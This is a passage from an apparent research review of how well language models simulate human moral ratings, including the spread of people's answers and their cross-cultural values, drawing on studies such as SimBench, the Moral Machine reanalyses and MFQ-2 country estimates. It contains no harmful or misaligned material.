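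The drop in correlation somewhat exaggerates the failure. The rewording moved nearly all the human averages to between −2 and +2, which removed the two clusters that had made a high correlation easy to get. Even a good model would probably have scored below 0.99 on the new set. The average change in rating is better evidence because it doesn't depend on those clusters. It shows that the models often rated the reworded scenarios as they had rated the originals.

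### The reply: were the new sentences fair?

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, argue that much of this failure comes from the questions. Dillion also led the 2023 paper, so this is partly a defence of the earlier result. Some of the reworded scenarios are odd. One reads "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another someone closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. Schröder and colleagues had warned both people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that these weren't errors, but the warning doesn't make it clear how moral such behaviours are.

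To test the objection, Dillion and colleagues asked people how confusing each scenario was. The reworded scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals, and people's moral ratings of them also varied more. The models were 1.08 points further from the human averages on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. This gap fell to 0.63 after the researchers adjusted for confusion, and to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant, after they also adjusted for how much people's ratings varied.

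That is weaker support for the reply than it may seem. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with either no gap or the whole original gap. The second adjustment is also questionable. People's ratings may vary because a sentence is confusing or because the moral question is hard, and a simulation ought to work on hard questions too. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment can't rule out a real weakness of this kind.

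Confusion doesn't explain the clearest failures either. The sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners is ordinary, and so is one about a marathon runner. The runner took a shortcut to win in the original scenario, but runs on the course to win in the reworded one. People rated the reworded version 1.22 on average, and GPT-4o mini rated it −3.90.

The stronger part of Dillion and colleagues' reply is a new set of scenarios. They wrote a coherent variant of 72 of the original scenarios, changing features such as how much harm the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was or whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, provided the human ratings. On the new scenarios, the correlation with average human ratings was 0.89 for GPT-3.5, 0.94 for GPT-4o mini, and 0.95 for GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B. On the originals, it was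 0.97 or 0.98. The models' average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the models had not just memorised published ratings. It is weaker evidence that they can detect when one word reverses the meaning of a familiar sentence, because the new scenarios changed more than a word or two. If the replacement words themselves sound good or bad, a model can match human ratings from those words alone, without interpreting the whole sentence. Schröder and colleagues chose changes that this shortcut would miss. The two studies therefore tested different abilities, and both results can be right.

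Despite the high correlations, GPT-5's ratings on the new scenarios were typically off by about one point (root mean squared error). When Dillion and colleagues split their human sample in half at random, the two halves' mean ratings differed by only 0.23 points on average. They found no sign that GPT-5's ratings were too high or too low overall, but that test would not detect a model that overrates good acts and underrates bad ones, because the two errors cancel out. They cite work by Grizzard and colleagues that found this pattern in ChatGPT.

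The reply is fairly encouraging for a researcher who wants to simulate ratings of clear, newly written scenarios. Thirty sentences and four models, none newer than 2024, are too little evidence for Schröder and colleagues' conclusion that language models do not simulate human psychology. But their advice to check the model against people for each new use still holds. The main comparison of the two sets of scenarios averages over all four models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5's ratings would have reflected the prisoners' guilt.

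### Asking for the spread of answers

The reply's second argument concerns variance compression. Dillion and colleagues asked each model to rate every scenario 500 times, the kind of repeated sampling that gave Jang and colleagues too little variety with GPT-4o. They compared the results with what they got by asking the models directly about the spread of human ratings. In one prompt, they asked what share of people would choose each point on the scale. In others, they asked for the average and standard deviation, then used these to build a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the ends of the scale.

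The table gives the share of simulated ratings that would have to move to another point on the scale to match the human distribution, so lower is better.

| Model | 500 repeated ratings | Average and standard deviation | Share at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3 32B | 63% | 37% | 55% |

Asking about the distribution was better in every case, often by half. Qwen did poorly when asked for nine separate shares, and returned usable ones for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

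The comparison is not quite fair, because the repeated prompt asked the model how ethical the act was, while the other prompts asked how a sample of people would rate it. Part of the improvement may come from asking for a prediction instead of the model's own verdict. A second dataset, from an international survey on family and gender roles, largely avoids this problem. There the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, and GPT-4.1 still had 52% of its answers in the wrong place, compared with 13% when it estimated the shares. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 55% and 24%. Persona prompts based on real participants' demographics came in between, at 37%.

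The survey data appeared in August 2025, after both models' training had ended, so the results can't have been in their training data. But this was the fifth round of that survey module, and data from earlier rounds may have helped. Asking for shares also produces no individual respondents, so a researcher who wants to know whether the people who gave one answer also gave another still needs simulated individuals. Those simulations remained poor. The answers of Llama's personas correlated at only 0.28 with those of the real participants they were based on.

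Dillion and colleagues found that models mostly can't indicate which of their estimates to distrust. GPT-5's stated confidence in its moral ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how far they were from the human averages, and GPT-4o mini was slightly more confident when its ratings were further off. The models were better at judging people's uncertainty. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, and its predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario had a correlation of 0.81 with their actual ratings. Researchers can therefore use GPT-5 to find badly written questions before a study begins, but they can't discard its low-confidence answers and assume that the rest are accurate.

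### Changing "Case 1" to "(A)"

The reply doesn't cover changes that keep the meaning the same, such as new labels for the answers. The best test of these uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked the public whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 up to 50,000 such choices, each between a "Case 1" and a "Case 2". For each attribute, such as age or species, Takemoto calculated how much it changed a model's chance of sparing a group, averaged over the rest of the scenario. Like people, most of the models preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones, though GPT-4's preferences in particular were stronger than people's.

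Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and got nearly identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

Oh and Demberg found an error in Takemoto's original design that made a model appear to have moral preferences even if it always picked the same label. Case 1 saved the larger group in 75% of the choices about group size and the pets in about 75% of the choices between pets and humans, so a model that printed "Case 1" every time would seem to value saving more lives and to prefer pets to people. Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set, in which each outcome was equally likely to come first, and measured preferences that differed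 substantially from Takemoto's on many attributes.

They then tested four open models on the balanced set in 16 formats, varying the labels, the order of the options and details such as punctuation.

| Model | Answers that changed when only the labels became (A) and (B) | Answers identical in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% |
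| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% |

The last column is a strict measure, because an answer counts only if it stays the same in every format. But changing the labels alone still altered a fifth of the largest model's decisions. Oh and Demberg conclude that current models are not capable of complex moral reasoning.

Their own data suggest that the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was unstable on only some attributes. For each attribute, they picked out about 1,000 choices between groups that differed only in that attribute, and counted an answer as changed unless it was the same across three prompts. Random answers would change 75% of the time by this count. The model's answers changed 16% of the time between humans and pets and 22% between larger and smaller groups, but 59% between young and old and 70% between men and women. So its preferences were fairly stable on species and group size, while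 its answers on gender depended almost entirely on the prompt format. This resembles Huang's finding that wording matters most when a model rates two courses of action about equally. The instability on age is still a serious problem for simulation, since people in the original experiment clearly favoured the young.

A control experiment supports this reading. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. Llama 2 was right only 51% of the time with the letters, so its dilemma answers may show little more than a preference for "(B)". Oh and Demberg didn't run the reformulations on GPT-4, and the newest model in their study dates from 2024. Balancing the order of the options and swapping the labels take little effort, and a study of any model should do both.

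### "Must" and "ought"

A model can give too much weight to words that carry moral meaning. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to sentences from two collections, one describing duties and the other describing everyday behaviour that involves no obligation. People and GPT-4o then rated how far each sentence expressed an obligation, from 0 (none) to 5 (a clear obligation).

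| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday behaviour, with an obligation word | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Everyday behaviour, without one | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Duties, with an obligation word | 4.17 | 4.95 |
| Duties, without one | 3.11 | 0.30 |

The added word raised people's ratings of everyday behaviour by 1.43 points and GPT-4o's by 4.80. Park and colleagues concentrate on cases where GPT-4o rates an obligation as stronger than people do, but the largest gap in their figures is in the opposite direction. When a sentence described a duty without using one of the words, people rated it 3.11 and GPT-4o rated it 0.30. One of the paper's examples is a father of two updating his children's emergency contacts at school. A simulated sample based on GPT-4o would miss many obligations that people recognise from the situation alone.

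In larger tests on several models, Park and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no classification instead. On average, the models classified 86% of the everyday sentences as obligations when "must" was added and 64% when "have to" was added. This may be partly because the models were asked whether each sentence was "deontic", a term from logic for statements about obligation and permission. "You must bring an umbrella" arguably is deontic, even though nobody has a duty to carry one. When the models were asked whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o's positive answers for everyday sentences fell almost to zero, with or without the added word, but some other models' answers still depended on the word.

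Examples helped more consistently. When the prompt included two positive and two negative examples and an instruction to reason, six models classified an average of 28% of everyday sentences as obligations, down from 88%, while the share for real duties stayed at 95%. The added words also had little effect in 110 scenarios where something prevented a person from meeting an obligation and the model had to decide whether the obligation still applied. The bias therefore seems strongest when a model labels a single sentence, as many survey questions ask it to do.

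## Everyday conflicts on which people disagree

The correlations in the last section used average ratings, which hide disagreement, and people often disagree about everyday conflicts. In one example, someone can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but refuses because they have two children. Some people think the children come first, and others think the brother deserves the help.

Suppose people split 50 to 50 on this refusal, and a model asked about it 100 times approves 95 times. The distance between the two sets of answers, again the share that would have to change to match people's, is 0.45. If people had split 95 to 5, the same model would have been exactly right. For any number of possible answers, the distance between the human shares P and the model's shares Q is

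distance = ½ Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

The ½ corrects for counting every misplaced answer twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. On a test with 90 questions that split people 95 to 5 and 10 that split them evenly, this model's average distance would be only 0.045. That average would look excellent even though the model would be badly wrong on all 10 evenly split questions.

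### Verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) measured this distance on real conflicts in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which is also the source of the graduate school example. They collected posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also used, along with replies that gave a verdict and a reason. To make models less likely to recall the original threads, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post as a neutral retelling and kept only the retellings that GPT-4o mini no longer identified as forum posts.

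The rewriting also reduced the models' bias toward the narrator. On the original posts, the models matched commenters well when more than 90% of commenters backed the narrator, but much less well when more than 90% condemned them. On the retellings, the models matched commenters about equally well in both cases.

The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. Russo and colleagues asked ten models, none newer than early 2025, whether the behaviour in each dilemma was acceptable, repeating the question once for every human verdict. The table gives the average distance from the human verdicts for some of the models and for three other methods.

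| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Personas with an age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Personas with age, gender and politics inferred from Reddit activity | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Panel of different models | 0.29 | 0.22 |

At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which explains the larger distances in the first column. Personas didn't help much. The panel, which drew each answer from a randomly chosen model, did best, presumably because different models sometimes give different answers even when each one rarely varies its own.

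Even the better scores are poor. Russo and colleagues took nearly equal numbers of dilemmas from five bands of consensus, ranging from bare majorities to near unanimity, so on average about 75% of commenters supported the majority verdict. GPT-4o mini's average distance of about 0.25 is therefore what a model would get by flipping a coin on every dilemma, or by always giving the majority verdict.

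The models' verdicts were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed, and the distance grew as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, the distance reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. When commenters split evenly, a distance of 0.34 means a model gives one of the two verdicts 84% of the time.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found even less variety in two somewhat newer models. They asked for verdicts on 200 posts from the same forum 15 times each, at a temperature of 0.4, and measured the variety with normalised entropy:

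H = −Σ p log p / log K

Here p is the share of answers giving each verdict, and K is the number of possible verdicts, which is five. H is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when every verdict is equally common. H averaged 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.043 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 must have given the same verdict all 15 times on at least 70% of the posts. A later section describes similarly low variation among simulated judges.

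Changing the presentation affected the verdicts much more than repeating the question did. Trivial edits to a post changed 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling it from a different point of view changed 24%. In a separate test, only 36% of verdicts stayed the same across three ways of asking for the judgement. Researchers could change the prompt in these ways to get more varied answers, but there is no evidence that this variety reflects the disagreements people actually have.

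### The reasons models give

Russo and colleagues also compared the moral values that people and models mentioned in their reasons. They used a language model to extract the values, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
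| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten most common values in each group | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models relied on them far more heavily. Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values the models most underused. A researcher who used these models to learn why people object to something would get the main reasons but miss many of the less common ones.

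Newer models show a similar pattern even when their verdicts agree with people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short scenarios, and each model matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time. In one part of the test, people and models who judged an act wrong also picked their reasons from a list of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and justice. The overlap between two respondents was the number of principles both picked, divided by the number that at least one of them picked. It averaged 0.69 between two of these models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. The human figures come from only five annotators, three for each scenario, so they are weak evidence of how much the wider public varies.

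### Drawing values before asking for a verdict

To restore the missing variety, Russo and colleagues gave each simulated commenter a different set of values. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, starts by counting how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons. It then estimates a distribution of values for each topic:

topic distribution ~ Dirichlet(α × overall frequencies)

A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to generate random sets of shares that add up to one. The number α controls how closely the shares for a topic follow the overall frequencies. For each human verdict on a dilemma, the method draws a profile of values from the topic's distribution and prompts the model to judge by that profile alone. One simulated commenter's profile might give the most weight to family, and another's to autonomy. The profile doesn't include a verdict, so the method works only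 if different values lead the model to different conclusions.

It worked well on the original dilemmas, where the average distance fell from 0.22 for the panel to 0.08. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles based on moral foundations, a psychological scheme with only a few broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, did not improve on the panel.

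In a second test, on 300 new dilemmas, the distance fell from 0.24 to 0.11. This test gives a better idea of what to expect elsewhere, because the result on the original dilemmas benefited from value frequencies taken from the same discussions and from a well-chosen α. On the original dilemmas, changing α from 10 to 5 raised the distance to 0.14, and changing it to 20 raised the distance to 0.12.

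Russo and colleagues also report that the distance on the most divided dilemmas fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The second figure is doubtful, because with 32 random draws, even sampling from the exact human split would miss an even split by about 0.07 on average. The method also depends on a large collection of human reasons, in this case from a mostly Western, English-speaking forum. It makes fuller use of human data but can't replace collecting it.

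### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, economic choices, personality questionnaires and moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. It tested how well 45 models could predict the share of people choosing each answer. Assistants had to state the percentages. For base models, Hu and colleagues used the probability the model gave to each answer letter.

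The score compares a model's prediction with a guess that gives every answer the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from people to model / distance from people to even guess)

A score of 100 means the model predicted the human shares exactly, 0 means it did no better than the even guess, and a negative score means it did worse. If people split 80 to 20, the even guess is 0.30 away. A model that predicts 95 to 5 is 0.15 away and scores 50. If people split 60 to 40, the same prediction is 0.35 away while the even guess is only 0.10 away, so the score is −250. When people split evenly, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, which also makes extreme scores less common.

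The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so it closed about 40% of the gap between an even guess and the human answers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

The scores behind these averages varied widely between datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, but −38 on the Moral Machine's choices about self-driving cars. All five leading models scored below zero on the Moral Machine, which fits Takemoto's finding that GPT-4's preferences in these dilemmas were stronger than people's. They also scored below zero on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for one's own gain. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to behave well may make it harder for them to simulate people with unattractive traits. Scores also fell when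 the models simulated particular groups, a problem discussed in the section on opinion polls.

Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. Among the Qwen2.5 assistants, the score was −12 with 3 billion parameters, 24 with 32 billion and 28 with 72 billion. More reasoning had little effect, raising o4-mini's score by about one point and lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by about one.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) found that most simulations of opinions and behaviour should improve quickly as models grow. The exceptions included people's aversion to risk, which larger models did not match any better. Ziems and colleagues used base models because they expected post-training to reduce the variety of answers.

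Hu and colleagues measured that effect by comparing 13 base models with the assistants built from them. They grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 when there are two possible answers. On more evenly divided questions, the assistants scored lower than their base models.

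Further analysis found that post-training directly added 6.5 points, probably because it made the models better at following instructions, but it also narrowed their predictions, which took away 1.7 points. Centaur, the Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, avoided much of the narrowing but still scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary assistant.

The base models' advantage on divided questions is better evidence that post-training narrows predictions than that base models capture how people disagree. A model with no information about people's views that spreads its probabilities evenly will be nearly right whenever people are evenly split. The base models and assistants also answered in different formats, which could account for some of the difference.

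### Why training toward one answer has this effect

Suppose 55% of the people who rate a model's answers to a dilemma prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B. A model that always gives A will match a rater's preference 55% of the time, while one that gives A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time will match it only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). The second model represents the raters accurately, but training that rewards approval favours the first, which overstates support for A by 45 percentage points. If 95% of raters prefer A, the same training still favours always giving A, but this overstates support by only 5 points. Such training therefore distorts simulated judgement mostly on questions that divide people.

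In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard result for training with such a penalty:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. In the example, a common method of turning raters' choices into rewards would give A a reward ln(55/45), or about 0.20, higher than B's. If the original model gave A and B equal probability, the trained model would give A 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 10 and 98% with β = 20. A slight majority among raters can thus lead the model to give the same answer almost every time.

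By contrast, a base model is trained to predict text. It incurs a large penalty whenever that text contains an answer to which it gave a very low probability, so it has to give minority views some probability. Hu and colleagues explain their results by this difference between training that covers all the answers that occur and training that concentrates on the best one.

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether models trained toward one side of a disagreement can still take the other. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on disagreements about cultural values, such as whether the individual or the group comes first. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched it. Persona prompts rely on this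 ability, so they may fail to bring back views that training has suppressed. However, the experiment isolated one kind of training pressure, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims.

Ratings aren't the only cause of narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the Olmo 3 models' written answers varied in meaning after each stage of training. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning from example answers, which came from only two other models. The ordinary assistant learned from more varied examples and lost 38% at that stage, then another 23% when trained on preferences between answers. Making the reasoning version answer without reasoning did not restore the variety. These figures average over 15 tasks, including mathematics and programming, where less variety can mean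 fewer mistakes. But some of the reasoning version's steepest losses, 78% in one dataset, came on tasks meant to draw out different perspectives on contested topics.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further training on examples can correct either error.

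### Ratings of imaginary families

Variance compression also affects experiments in which people rate something on a scale. *Family ideals in an era of low fertility* (Aassve et al., 2024) used a factorial survey, which shows people short descriptions whose features vary independently, to estimate how much each feature affects the rating. People in several countries valued good communication within the family, respect in the wider community and sufficient money.

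Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026), in *AI as Respondent*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek on descriptions of this kind in English and Chinese. They compared the models' ratings with those of 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States, and drew the personas from real participants' profiles. Like people, the models gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. They also ranked the features' importance in broadly the same order as people did.

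However, the variance of the simulated ratings was only 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. The models also gave too much weight to harmony and respect and missed differences between men's and women's answers. Total variance combines differences in ratings between the families described with disagreement about the same family. Overrating harmony and respect should increase the differences between families, so the models probably understated disagreement about the same family by more than the difference in total variance.

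Too little variance can mislead a researcher even when the estimated effect is right. Suppose better communication raises a family's rating by half a point. That is 0.32 standard deviations with a human variance of 2.5, but 0.48 with a simulated variance of 1.1, so the effect looks about 50% larger. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who used the simulated ratings to plan a human study would recruit fewer than half the people needed.

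### When only the direction matters

Variance compression does less harm when a researcher only wants to know which of two descriptions people will rate higher. If a model pulls every rating toward the average, the family with better communication still gets the higher rating. The family experiment supports this use, at least for the main features. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites earlier work in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters.

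The European data from Suchecki and Florès show a similar pattern. Simulated answers correlated with the typical answer for each person's profile at 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, while real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44. But the simulated answers correlated with those of the individuals they were based on at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès therefore consider simulated respondents useful for exploring the direction of effects and comparing broad parts of the population, but not for studying differences among people with similar profiles.

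Researchers need a human baseline to check a model's estimates of the size of an effect, the share of people holding a minority view, or the differences between men and women. On a closely divided question, the model can even favor the wrong side. If 52% of people disapprove of an act and 48% approve, a model that approves 84% of the time makes the minority view look like a consensus.

Comparing two versions of a question can also fail if the model's answers are nearly unanimous. Suppose a change in the story reduces disapproval among people from 60% to 45%. A model that disapproves every time in both versions will show no effect, however often the researcher repeats the question. GPT-4's answers about the snow shovels were often unanimous, so this is a real risk. Asking the model for a rating or for the share of people who would disapprove, instead of a verdict, at least allows a difference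 to appear.

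## Estimating the moral values of other countries

Much of the human data in the last three sections came from Americans or from English-language forums. Researchers may also want to simulate people in Nigeria or Indonesia, whose values may differ from those of most of the writers a model learned from. Several recent studies have compared models' answers with survey responses from dozens of countries.

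### Estimates for 48 countries

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked models to estimate the moral concerns of people in 48 countries. They used the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), in which people rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, from 1 to 5. The statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", cover six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match what people contribute), loyalty, authority and purity.

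The human baseline came from 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers adjusted these people's answers to reflect each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate each statement. They asked every question ten times, collecting 103,680 answers, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. Because the prompts asked the models to predict other people's ratings, the errors are harder to dismiss as the models giving their own moral views.

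The researchers looked at whether the models overestimated or underestimated each country's moral concern, and at how far the whole set of six estimates was from people's answers. An invented country shows why both are useful:

| | People | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.2 | 4.3 | +0.1 |
| Equality | 3.6 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Proportionality | 3.9 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Loyalty | 4.1 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
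| Authority | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| Purity | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Average | 3.97 | 3.73 | −0.23 |

On average, the model underestimates this country's moral concern by 0.23 points, which seems minor on a five-point scale. The second measure is the Euclidean distance:

distance = √Σ(model − people)²

Here the distance is √1.04, or about 1.02. If the model had been 0.23 points too low on every concern, the average error would have been the same, but the distance would have been only 0.57. The actual distance is larger because of the big errors on equality and purity, which the average partly hides.

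Compared with the real data, the GPT models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries. Their estimates were furthest from the real data for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

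Zewail and colleagues call this stereotyping, by analogy with people who think their own group is more moral than outsiders. But a model that had no information about national differences could make similar errors. If people outside the West report stronger moral concern than Westerners, a model that gave every country the same middling estimate would be too high for Canada and too low for Nigeria. Zewail described the early results in a similar way, saying that the models seemed to assume that everyone endorses moral values to the same degree (quoted in Sales, 2025). The models' raw estimates would distinguish the two explanations, because they should be lower for Nigeria than for Canada if the models are stereotyping in this way, and roughly equal if they lack information about national differences.

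### Different errors on different questions

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, a study deposited at the IMT School in Lucca, put 13 survey questions to GPT-4o mini in the languages that surveyors had used in each country. They recorded the model's own answers instead of asking it to estimate each country's values. Each question asks whether an action can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The human answers came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two large programmes that survey people's values in many countries. For countries with several survey languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers by how many people had used each language. Nigeria's score, for example, was weighted 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

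The model agreed most with people in English-speaking and Western European countries. The researchers also clustered questions on which its errors varied across countries in similar ways, and found four groups of errors.

| Questions | Model compared with people | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Civic duty: false benefit claims, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribes | Much stricter in most countries | Almost none |
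| Personal and bioethical: homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Fairly close in Western countries, further off elsewhere | Much smaller than among people, with answers in the Western range |
| Public order: death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting outside the West, mixed within it | Western and other countries overlap, as they do among people |
| Political violence | Generally more accepting | Larger than among people |

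The paper is inconsistent about the second row. In the results, Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter than people outside the West on personal questions. In the discussion, they write that its answers collapse toward the range of Western countries, where people accept these behaviours more, which would make it more permissive than people outside the West. The second account fits better with their comparison of countries. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, mainly because of these questions, and a model that was too strict about the stricter countries would have widened it.

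A single score for "Western bias" would hide most of this. If a model rated tax cheating 1.5 points too low and divorce 1.5 points too high for one country, its average error would be zero even though both answers were badly wrong. A score based on closeness to Western answers would not capture the model's error on civic duty, because the model was stricter than most Western populations. Pooling the questions could also make the overall differences between countries look about right, because the model missed national differences on divorce and exaggerated them on political violence.

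The result for political violence is the least secure, because it comes from one question. The phrase "political violence" may suggest a riot in one language and terrorism in another, and Vicario and colleagues suspect that the model's answers depend on how it interprets the question. The finding that the model is strict about civic duty is more convincing, because it rests on four questions and appeared in most countries. The study tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

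### Prompting in the local language

A model that learns a language from the people who write in it might also learn their values, so a question in Arabic might produce answers typical of Arabic speakers. Two studies from 2024 tested this idea on the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) generated 6,500 of these dilemmas and tested models on them in ten languages. Several models, including every version of Llama 2, refused or gave too many unusable answers, and three others chose more or less at random. The remaining four were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3. Their preferences changed with the language, but not in ways that matched the speakers' cultures, and no model reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries found in the human data.

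Some of their results may reflect the prompt more than the models' moral preferences. Llama 3 70B appeared to prefer saving pets to saving humans, and smaller groups to larger ones. The prompt told the model to choose one of two scenarios, each describing who would be killed. If a model instead named the group to be saved, it would seem to have the reverse of its actual preferences. Takemoto had asked which case was better for autonomous driving and found that GPT-3.5 preferred to save more people, while Vida and colleagues found the opposite.

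In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 19 models and 107 languages. They machine-translated 460 dilemmas into each language and presented the two options in both orders, which guards against the preference for one position that Oh and Demberg later found. Very few models matched human preferences overall, and how closely they matched varied considerably between languages.

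Prompting in local languages did not solve the problem in the two survey studies either. Zewail and colleagues collected new survey answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. When they prompted the models in the same languages, the models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. In the Lucca study, GPT-4o mini's answers varied between languages, but the languages that produced similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. Surveyors in that study had used only Spanish in twelve Latin American countries and territories, from Mexico to Argentina, so the model gave all twelve the same score, a limit that more training would not remove.

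To separate the effect of language from that of naming the country, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. It compared each model's answers in English, with no country named, to its answers under three other prompts: the question in the local language, that question with an instruction to answer as if from the country, and that question with a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The results show how much closer each prompt moved the model's answers to people's answers. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means that the model's answers moved further away.

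| Model | Local language only | Persona from the country | Prediction for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
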